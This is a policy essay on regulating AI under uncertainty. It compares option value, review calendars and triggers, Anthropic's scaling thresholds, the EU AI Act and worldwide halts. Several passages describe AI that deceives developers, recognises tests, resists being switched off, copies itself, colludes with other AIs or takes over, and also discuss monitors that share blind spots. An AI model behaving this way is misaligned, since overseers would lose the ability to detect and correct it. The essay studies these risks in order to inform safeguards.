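OpenAI's November 2026 proposal is similar in form and would raise limits on AI's capability as confidence in safety measures grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should set them or how anyone would enforce them. Their regulator can also see exactly how far the company has scaled up, whereas perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggests, is a rough guide.

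They did not see such a cap as urgent. In June 2026 they wrote that more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and that policy action might still be some way off. AI companies have since disclosed most of that year's agent incidents. The incidents did little lasting damage, but they are the kind of evidence that should affect a cap.

### Rules and investments can be hard to undo too

People who want to regulate early usually point out that a dangerous technology may be irreversible. Climate economists such as Charles Kolstad have shown that early action can be irreversible too. A government that delays cutting emissions can't easily remove the gas from the atmosphere later. But if it builds expensive equipment to cut emissions and the danger turns out to be small, it can't get the money back. The OECD says more generally that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, as well as the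 benefits it protects. It gives the example of fishing fleets, which owners can't readily convert to another use.

Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Suppose waiting, in the second row of the table, means banning the technology for one period. If the ban has a 50% chance of staying in force after people learn that the technology is safe, waiting is worth 4 instead of 8, which is no better than deploying the technology irreversibly. An agency that wants to keep its powers, or an industry that the ban protects from competition, could easily make the chance that high.

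Nobody can recover the benefits lost during a delay. If a ban on AI delays the discovery of a drug by two years, the patients who die in those two years gain nothing when the ban ends. The old advice to keep peanuts away from young children was also a precaution, and it probably caused some of the allergies it was meant to prevent. Even the possibility of stricter rules can discourage innovation. Gans cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a change that might have made companies liable for more of the harm implants cause.

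On the other hand, if a government waits, companies may invest so much that changing course becomes very expensive. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of nuclear power. Reactors cooled by heavy water initially cost less to run than those cooled by ordinary water, and were probably safer. But the US Navy's submarines used reactors cooled by ordinary water, so private companies built on that design and heavy-water reactors fell behind. By the time people became worried about safety, switching was expensive. AI companies have announced plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, and each one they build makes a later limit on AI more expensive.

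Gans still concludes that making companies pay for harm afterwards is often better than restricting a technology in advance. A regulator who acts early doesn't know which technology will prove harmful, and more research on the leading one may make it worth using despite the harm. But Gans assumes the harm is at most twice the benefit of a single innovation, which is reasonable for many products but excludes catastrophes. Liability can also discourage innovation, as it did with the implants.

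Some early rules are much easier to undo than others. If a government requires companies to report incidents and later finds the reports useless, it can drop the requirement and little is lost. If it bans a line of research for ten years, the researchers will have found other work by the time the ban ends. The risk of entrenching a bad rule is a much better argument against the ban than against the reports. The argument is weaker still against rules that produce evidence, because they make waiting more valuable.

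### If the harm stops people from responding

In all of these models, someone survives to learn the bad news and can act on it, but an AI that escaped human control might take away people's ability to act.

This affects even the first row of the table, where deploying now was worth 10 because people could withdraw the technology. Let w be the chance that they can still withdraw it if it turns out to be harmful. Deploying is then worth

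4 + 6w,

and it beats waiting only if w is more than two-thirds. A company that can easily switch off a well-behaved model has learned little about w, because the models that matter are the ones that would resist.

A loss of 30 is also far too small to represent a catastrophe. Suppose a harmful technology causes a single, permanent loss of 10,000, and the danger would become clear over time even without deployment. Deploying now beats waiting only if the chance of harm is below about 0.1%.

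Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly is stronger if the damage is greater and harder to reverse. But their timetable assumes that each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose that no AI could cause the disaster until year 30. The first 30 years would pass without one whether or not it was coming, so its probability should still be 20%. Their formula would put it at about 5%, and some industries would adopt AI because of a record that was no evidence of safety. Researchers would need tests that can tell a safe system from one that could cause a disaster later.

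In Gans's model, people adopt AI faster so that they can discover a harm and then respond to it. That reasoning fails if the harm itself removes their ability to respond, because they can't act on what they learned. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and the argument still holds for many of those harms. But it would be a mistake to use it to defend releasing a system that might be able to take over.

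A speed limit does better, because it applies before the harm occurs. The regulator can account for a very large possible loss by keeping the limit low until the evidence improves. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's model assumes that the technology grows only when the company scales it up, and that the regulator can always hold it where it is. An AI that copied itself onto other computers would break both assumptions. The limit would have to stop development before AI could do this, and the regulator would need some warning that this point was near.

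If neither time nor cautious use can reveal whether a technology is dangerous, waiting has no option value, and people who wait will eventually face the same gamble. Waiting can still help if they use the time to make the technology safer, which Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for in an extension of their model. Suppose nobody can tell whether the technology in the two-period example is harmful, but a period of research would halve the chance that it is, from 20% to 10%. Waiting and then deploying it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, or 6, compared with 4 for deploying now.

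Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 was mainly for safety work. The company can estimate fairly well how much it loses by waiting six weeks, but estimating how much the safety work reduces the risk is much harder.

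## Revising policy by calendar or by trigger

A speed limit that rises as evidence comes in, like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, works only if someone reviews the evidence. Policymakers can plan for this in advance by setting review dates or by naming a *trigger*, an event or measurement that starts a change whenever it occurs. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, and the US government publishes new Dietary Guidelines at least every five years. The Bank of England tried something closer to a trigger in August 2013, when it said it would not raise its interest rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%.

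The Bank had promised only to reconsider its rate once unemployment fell to 7%. It expected that to take about three years, but unemployment was below 7% within nine months. By then the Bank had decided that the economy still had room to grow, and it did not raise its rate until 2017.

Policymakers who revise policy by calendar don't need to know beforehand what will go wrong. The Fed's committee meets even when nothing seems wrong, and can discuss whatever has come up. A trigger can bring a change sooner, but only for a problem that somebody foresaw and can measure.

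How often to review a policy depends on how fast its subject changes and how fast evidence about it arrives. A five-year cycle suits dietary advice fairly well, since people's bodies hardly change in that time and the evidence can take decades. The Fed meets again long before the effects of its last decision can show, because the economy changes from month to month, and AI changes even faster than the economy.

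### How far AI moves between reviews

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

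If that rate held, the time horizon would grow over t months by a factor of

2^(t/3.6).

The Fed meets about every month and a half, and the task length would grow by a third between meetings. Over the five years between editions of the Dietary Guidelines, it would grow roughly 100,000-fold. A 27-hour task would become one that takes a person about 1,400 years of full-time work, and it is hard to say what such a task would be.

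The five-year figure is much less reliable than the six-week one. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's first estimate, based on models from 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, which would bring growth of about 380-fold in five years. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changes by as much as 10%. But even a 10% error in the doubling time behind the five-year figure would put growth anywhere from 36,000-fold to 375,000-fold.

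The time horizons are less certain than the trend. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress. Each doubling also doesn't necessarily represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

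METR's time horizon does not measure danger. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can check many of the answers. Models do worse where success takes judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The time horizon also leaves out what a model is inclined to do, what it can access and who is watching it. The 50% success rate has no fixed relation to risk, because a hacker who can try a hundred times needs a much lower rate, while a company that wants an AI to run a power station needs a far higher one. METR's trend is therefore useful for judging how soon a rule may need review, but of little use for deciding what the rule should be.

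### Five years of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so lawmakers added them during negotiations. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its obligations have been taking effect in stages since then, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, more than five years after proposing the law.

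As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also complete a wider review of those high-risk areas and of how well enforcement works by August 2028, and a review of the whole Act by August 2029. It must then repeat both every four years.

The Act also contains a trigger. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months.

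The first amendment came from outside this review calendar. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and negotiators agreed on it in May 2026 after failing to do so in April (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives both dates). Parliament passed it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). It took effect on July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply.

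Those rules cover AI in areas such as hiring, education and border control. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The delay is meant to give time to finish technical standards, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The amendment also banned some further uses of AI and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

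The Commission had proposed replacing the original date with a trigger. The high-risk rules would have applied some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Lawmakers dropped the trigger and kept those dates. Companies now know when they must comply, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to amend the law again or enforce it without them.

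Here is how much METR's time horizon would grow during each of these processes.

| Process | Length | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Fed meeting to the next | 6 to 7 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Amending the AI Act, from proposal to force | 8 months | About 5 times | About 2 times |
| Writing the AI Act, from proposal to force | 39 months | About 2,000 times | About 50 times |
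| One edition of the Dietary Guidelines to the next | 5 years | About 100,000 times | About 380 times |

The last column better reflects what happened while the EU was writing the Act, because METR's seven-month estimate covers those years. A legislature could not keep up with either rate by amending its laws more often. It can instead write laws that let an agency change the details, as the EU did with the computing threshold, or that set in advance what will happen when AI reaches a certain point.

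### If-then commitments

AI companies have tried the second approach in their safety frameworks. An *if-then commitment* has the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays the model if they aren't. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, helped popularise the idea. It appeals to people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, because they can agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

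The latest version of Anthropic's framework in force this autumn is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates research, including on AI itself, which could make every other danger arrive faster. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year made AI training 9 times more effective, a doubled year would make it 81 times more effective.

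Anthropic's experts weigh the evidence on whether a model has crossed the threshold and publish their reasoning in a risk report every three to six months. The company used to specify tests in advance but found that they went out of date. The chief executive and a designated officer approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' AI being risky anyway.

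Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats from staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and an outside review of its risk reports. The policy recommends much more for the industry, such as a strong argument that not even a company's chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard regardless of what competitors do. It promises to delay development to meet the standard only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with comparable models is containing the risk.

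Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research several times since adding it in October 2024. It split the threshold in two in March 2025 and rewrote it in February 2026. In April it clarified that it meant doubling progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing overall, even if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

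That last change narrowed the trigger. If a shortage of chips halves the pace of progress while AI doubles it, the overall pace stays the same and the threshold isn't met. Anthropic chose this because it wants to detect acceleration that feeds on itself, and a steady pace may simply continue. But when the shortage ends, the overall pace will double at once.

The narrower trigger was still met within four months. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company called this conclusion uncertain.

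### What a trigger needs

A trigger can prevent harm only if four things are true:

1. The signal comes before the harm.
2. Somebody can measure it reliably.
3. There is enough time left to respond.
4. Somebody is bound to act on it.

Anthropic's threshold does fairly well on the first. A rule that waited for faster progress to appear in test results would be late, because the research behind those results would already be finished. Anthropic counts what it expects as well as what it observes, so it can act earlier, much as a central bank acts on an inflation forecast, but outsiders have to trust the forecast. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes publishing some earlier signals, including how much of its AI research AI does and how well people oversee its agents.

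Measurement is a bigger problem. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than double. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

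No one can measure such a factor precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Suppose the true factor is 2.1 and estimates of it have a standard error of 0.2. Then 31% of estimates will fall below 2 and fail to set off the trigger. Setting the trigger at 1.7 would cut that to about 2% but cause more false alarms. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin, which required action well before a model reached a dangerous level. The company dropped the specific margin in 2024 because nobody could yet say with confidence how large it should be. That uncertainty seems to favor a generous margin over none.

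The margin also determines how much time is left to respond. If a trigger goes off when ability is 1/k of the dangerous level, and ability doubles every D months, the warning lasts

D × log₂ k months.

A sixfold margin lasts 18 months with a doubling every seven months, and a little over nine months with a doubling every 3.6. In the faster case, a company that tests every six months might not notice the change for six of those nine months, leaving about three to decide what to do and put safeguards in place. The EU took eight months to amend its AI Act, and most of the changes were postponements. The same margin therefore gives less time as progress speeds up, and a crossed trigger goes unnoticed until the next scheduled check. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months. It once finished three days late, and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality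 tests. That was a sensible reason, but the longer interval leaves less warning.

Company frameworks are weakest on the fourth condition. Anthropic's threshold was reached in November, but its policy did not oblige it to stop anything. The company chose to delay pretraining its next model that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asks for legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. A law could bind every American company at once, which no company can do alone.

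### When revision weakens the rule

Making a rule easy to improve also makes it easy to weaken. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far from the next threshold or already had the required safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite replaced such promises with plans and recommendations. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments.

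A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, makes the objection in a more general form. If people had in 2020 written triggers for pausing AI development, one would probably have been AI that appears to deceive its developers. Models have now done that or come close, and nobody has paused. The post concludes that companies should act as if they had made those commitments and stop development.

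The usual objection to triggers is that old ones were often wrong. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, and one of its early tests of autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of autonomy it had first considered did not need those safeguards. Public models can now often complete much longer tasks, and no catastrophe has followed. A pause at eight hours might have done a lot of harm and prevented little. But the agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026 were doing long tasks by themselves, so the people who chose that trigger were right to worry about autonomy.

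Anthropic has changed its rules for different reasons. The April and July revisions were about what the threshold should measure, while the February rewrite was about competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, no trigger will stop any of them. GovAI thinks it is better on balance to admit such constraints than to keep promises that a company won't follow. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't replace the promise that was dropped.

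Monetary policy lets different people change different things. The Bank of England's committee can change its interest rate at any meeting, but it can't change the inflation target, which the government sets. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can likewise change the computing threshold, but it needs lawmakers to change the duties that follow from it. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive helps propose changes to both the thresholds and the safeguards, and the board approves them. Under the company's policy, changes can take effect the day they are published.

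A better rule would let a company tighten its safeguards at once but require notice and outside approval before it loosened them. Loosening should still be possible because it is sometimes right to relax a precaution, as it was when American pediatricians withdrew their advice to keep peanuts from young children.

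## Preparing for errors that cannot be corrected

Review dates and triggers protect people only while they can still change course. If nobody could correct an error, protection against it has to be in place beforehand and work even without warning.

Central banks hedge like this too, but against deep recessions and runaway inflation. They can choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Or they can weigh each outcome by its probability and how much harm it would do, so that an unlikely disaster still strongly influences the decision.

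### The least bad worst case

To follow Brainard's rule, a central bank has to know how likely each possible effect of its interest rate is. Suppose inflation is 2 points too high, and the bank knows only that each one-point rise in its rate lowers inflation by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. When those two extremes were equally likely, Brainard's rule gave a rise of 1.6 points, which could leave inflation 1.2 points too high. A rise of 2 points leaves inflation at most 1 point off target in either direction, and any other rise could leave it further off.

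Economists call this approach *minimax*, because it minimises the maximum loss. If g is the gap and the effect lies between l and h, the best rise is

x = 2g / (l + h).

Giannoni's *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (2002) derives such rules from the theory of two-player games. In effect, the bank picks a rule and an imaginary opponent picks the version of the economy in which that rule does worst. *Robust Policy Strategies* (2021) associates the approach with the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted it from engineering. The paper's example is a government that spends massively at the start of a pandemic to prevent the worst economic outcome.

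Rules designed for the worst case often call for bigger policy changes. Giannoni, in *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, finds that a central bank should probably respond more strongly to inflation when it is uncertain than when it is not. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, get the same result in most but not all cases, and find that the policies depend strongly on how the economist describes the uncertainty.

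In the example, if the bank decides that the effect might be as strong as 2.5, the best rise drops from 2 points to 1.33. If it decides that the effect might be as weak as 0.25, the best rise increases to 2.29. These changes are the same whether the added possibility has a chance of one in three or one in a million. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims objects that these methods are convenient shortcuts and not an improvement on weighing outcomes by their probability.

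### Insurance against a recession

Central bankers mostly weigh the probabilities, and they call this *risk management*. Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025) explained the approach to the Fed's rate-setting committee in *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*, a paper for its 2025 strategy review. The committee can usually plan for the most likely outcome if the risks are balanced. But it should also guard against a bad outcome if that outcome would do much more harm than a good one would do good, or if the risks lie mostly on one side.

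Their worked example begins with high inflation and low unemployment. The most likely forecast is a modest rise in unemployment, and the alternative is a recession. No recession is coming, but the policymaker starts out thinking one is likely and revises the odds as data arrive. It therefore sets a lower interest rate at first than it would if it knew the truth. Once it realises that a recession probably isn't coming, it raises the rate above the path it would have followed had it known from the start, because the earlier low rates have overstimulated the economy.

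The Fed's actual path looks similar. It cut its rate in December 2025, when several policymakers feared a wave of layoffs, and raised it in September 2026, though war and energy prices had affected the economy in between.

The low rate protects against a recession before anyone knows whether one is coming. But the policymaker needs data to know when to end this protection, and Garga and colleagues point out that learning more slowly can increase the expected losses. Someone also has to have thought of the recession as a possibility. The Fed's staff prepare only a few alternative scenarios for each meeting and attach no probabilities to them. Garga and colleagues worry that these scenarios may understate extreme risks, which people tend not to have in mind, but also that discussing extreme risks too often would crowd out discussion of more likely ones.

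### When doing too little is the costlier mistake

In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, Powell (2018) describes two cases in which a central bank should not start with a small policy change. The first is when it faces a severe event such as a financial crisis, or a long period with interest rates stuck near their floor. The second is when people may be about to stop believing that inflation will return to its target. In the second case, a weak first response, or even the expectation of one, could make the problem worse. In both cases, doing too little at first may make the problem harder to correct later.

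Powell was defending gradual rate rises at the time, so these cases were exceptions. Greenspan could keep waiting one more meeting in the late 1990s because people trusted inflation to come back down, and a mistaken delay would have done little harm. Powell also warned that the excesses before the last two recessions prior to 2018 appeared mainly in financial markets, so a central bank that watched only inflation would have missed them.

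*Policymakers' Uncertainty* (Cieslak, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether policymakers act more forcefully when they fear an unlikely disaster, using nearly verbatim transcripts of the Fed committee's meetings from 1987 to 2015. At each meeting the members discuss the economy and then decide on policy. The researchers used software to find expressions of uncertainty in the discussion of the economy and to match each one to its subject, such as inflation or the real economy. They then scored the policy discussion by how far its language favoured higher or lower interest rates.

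When members expressed more uncertainty about inflation, they went on to favour tighter policy. After allowing for the staff's forecasts and public measures of uncertainty, a one standard deviation rise in that uncertainty predicted a policy score 0.18 standard deviations tighter. It also predicted an interest rate 0.31 percentage points higher eight meetings later. Uncertainty about the real economy predicted easier policy, but the forecasts and public measures explained most of that link.

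Brainard's rule can't explain this result, since it would make policymakers move less in either direction. Cieslak and colleagues think the members feared that inflation might get out of control and the Fed would lose its credibility. In support, they find that the effect was strongest when the Fed expected inflation above its target, and that it came from the members' uncertainty, not the staff's.

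This correlation doesn't show that the members were right to be tough. Their worries did not predict higher inflation, which is what we would expect if tough policy had prevented it, but also if there had been no danger. Any successful precaution against an AI catastrophe will leave the same doubt about whether it was needed.

### Resilience, if AI is a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, because companies have to build products around it and reorganise their work. They expect companies to trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early, while the stakes were low. They regard AI that deceives its developers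 as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a model's internals and using other AI to detect the deception.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls a catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help establish whether it is. The paper compares it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But for AI those measurements are mostly tests, and the models of 2026 have become good at recognising tests, which weakens the evidence from them. Good behaviour on lower-stakes tasks is also weak evidence if a model could tell that misbehaving would gain it nothing yet.

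Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to agree, and they don't think policymakers can just compromise between the experts' views, because a defence against one danger may make another worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate economic and political power. They therefore favour policies that do good, or at least no harm, even if the beliefs behind them turn out to be wrong. Their main recommendation is *resilience*, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working.

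Much of this is uncontroversial, including early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. A 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, which would make an attack harder whether or not AI had helped plan it. It also calls for AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. It accepts that the slow spread of AI through business gives no protection against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before using it.

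They oppose *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. When many products rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They think restrictions would gain little time unless governments kept tightening them, because models with published weights are only months behind the best ones. If a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, a country that had relied on restrictions would have little else to protect it.

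Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience has its own practical weakness. A government can restrict a few companies by executive order, but to make a whole society resilient it has to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, which American governments have been bad at.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may well arrive gradually even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. It says the policy conclusions of the paper it answers may still be correct, because keeping defences from falling behind is even more important when a technology is abnormal.

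Their recommendation to cautiously promote open models is harder to reconcile with uncertainty. They accept that these models might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course, but that would come too late for any weights that developers had already published.

### Not building superintelligence

Yudkowsky thinks that no hedge is good enough at present levels of understanding. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he argues that careful engineers succeed partly because they know which projects to refuse. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops ageing would say no, because nobody knows what a working virus of that kind would look like. Good safety procedures wouldn't change the engineer's answer, since they can only help a design that is already sound work as intended.

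His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) calls for a worldwide legal ban on making AI more capable. He argues that closing 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of people, and that a ban in one country would leave its citizens exposed to a superintelligence built abroad. He rejects violence by individuals, which he says would not stop AI either, but wants governments to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails.

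Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has drafted a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
- Anyone who uses more than 10²² needs approval and monitoring.
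- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.

People could go on using existing models. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

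Scher and colleagues want every country to join because they estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before China caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition, since none has an interest in a technology that nobody can control.

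A halt would keep open the option of building superintelligence later, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would go without the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might use their new powers to oppress people. They think the risk of oppression would be greater without the agreement. They still favor a halt because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable and see no other acceptable protection against an AI takeover.

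### Several safeguards instead of one

Others would keep building more capable AI but not rely on any single protection. A company might train a model to behave well, restrict what it can reach, monitor what it does and require a person to approve important actions. Narayanan and Kapoor also value such layers, especially those outside the AI itself, such as a bank's controls on payments. Carlsmith would also try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI.

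Suppose that a developer has three safeguards, and each fails 10% of the time for reasons of its own. All three then fail together only 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance of an error that disables all of them at once. The chance of total failure is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001,

or about 5.1%. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower it only to about 5.0%, while halving the chance of the shared error would lower it to 2.6%.

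Shared errors are easy to create by accident. When Anthropic searched its records for misbehaviour by its Claude models, it had Claude review the results. If the reviewer shared a blind spot with the models under review, it could have missed an incident and left Anthropic unaware of it. A reviewer from another company might help, but not if both companies had trained their models on similar data with similar methods.

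Spreading power among many AIs has the same weakness. Yudkowsky adds that several superintelligences could strike a deal that served them all and left people out. An interest in the deal would be enough, even if they shared no flaw in their training.

### Two questions for any precaution

A precaution against an error that nobody can correct should work even if nobody foresees the error, and no single error should be able to disable the precaution completely.

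| Precaution | Does it work if nobody sees the error coming? | Could one error disable all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Often, if enough of society survives to respond | Unlikely for most attacks, but a takeover could do it |
| Layered safeguards | Partly, since one layer can catch what another missed | Yes, if the layers share a weakness |
| Many AIs that restrain one another | Yes, against a single rogue AI | Yes, if they cooperate or share a flaw |
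| A few tightly controlled developers | Only if their controls happen to cover it | Yes, for example if someone steals the weights |
| A worldwide halt | Yes, if the limit is low enough | Yes, if one secret project succeeds |

Resilience works well against the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A hospital that keeps backups can recover from an attack that nobody predicted. But people must be free to carry out the recovery, so resilience helps much less against an AI that has taken control. An essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), calls other efforts at resilience meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

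A halt does best on the first question, because people can avoid building a superintelligence without knowing how it would go wrong. It does less well on the second. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years a developer could stay under the limit of 10²⁴ operations and still match a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Inspectors would probably find it harder to notice a few researchers with a new idea than large buildings full of expensive hardware.

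The two kinds of precaution can support each other. If a halt failed, resilient hospitals and power grids would still be useful, and so would people trained to notice unusual AI activity. The two kinds conflict mainly over open models and how much power governments would need to enforce a halt.

### The worst cases of stopping

If an AI takeover is the only catastrophe considered, worst-case reasoning (minimax) favours a halt. But a halt could also end in catastrophe. Officials who controlled the world's advanced chips might use that power to rule permanently. An attack on an illegal data centre might start a nuclear war. A secret project might succeed after the open ones had stopped, with fewer people watching it. Once these outcomes are considered too, every option could end in catastrophe, and minimax may no longer favour one over another.

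The choice then depends on probabilities after all. Let p be the chance of a permanent catastrophe if development continues, and q the chance if the world halts. If such a catastrophe would cost L whatever its cause, and the halt costs C in lost benefits, a halt is better when

p − q > C / L.

If the catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the lost benefits, lowering its chance by only a tenth of a percentage point is enough to justify the halt, but a halt that raises the chance at all is a mistake. With stakes this high, the most important question is whether a halt would make a permanent catastrophe more or less likely, and the exact size of p matters much less.

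Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of p have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also argue that nonproliferation makes AI's dangers worse. That argument is stronger against giving a few companies exclusive control than against a halt that binds everyone, because nobody would be building the next model under a halt. Their warnings about enforcement still apply to a halt, which would need inspections in many countries for as long as it lasted.

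They also suggest judging how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who haven't caused them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A halt would do the first two but not necessarily the third, since governments could agree on it by treaty and legislatures could approve it. This route would make abuse less likely but take longer.

A halt seems the better choice if developers are close to an AI that could take over and have no good reason to expect their safeguards to hold. If such an AI is impossible or many decades away, the dangers of enforcing a halt matter more. Reporting rules, better security and defences against biological attack make sense either way, so governments have no good reason to delay them until they have decided whether to call a halt.

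### Estimates without a trial

People can test some of what p depends on, even though they can't measure p itself by running the world several times. To find out whether two monitors share a weakness, a developer could plant misbehaviour for them to catch. If each monitor misses 10% of the cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both should miss about 1% of them. If both miss 6%, the second monitor adds much less protection than it seems to. The test would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought to plant, and a more capable AI might find others.

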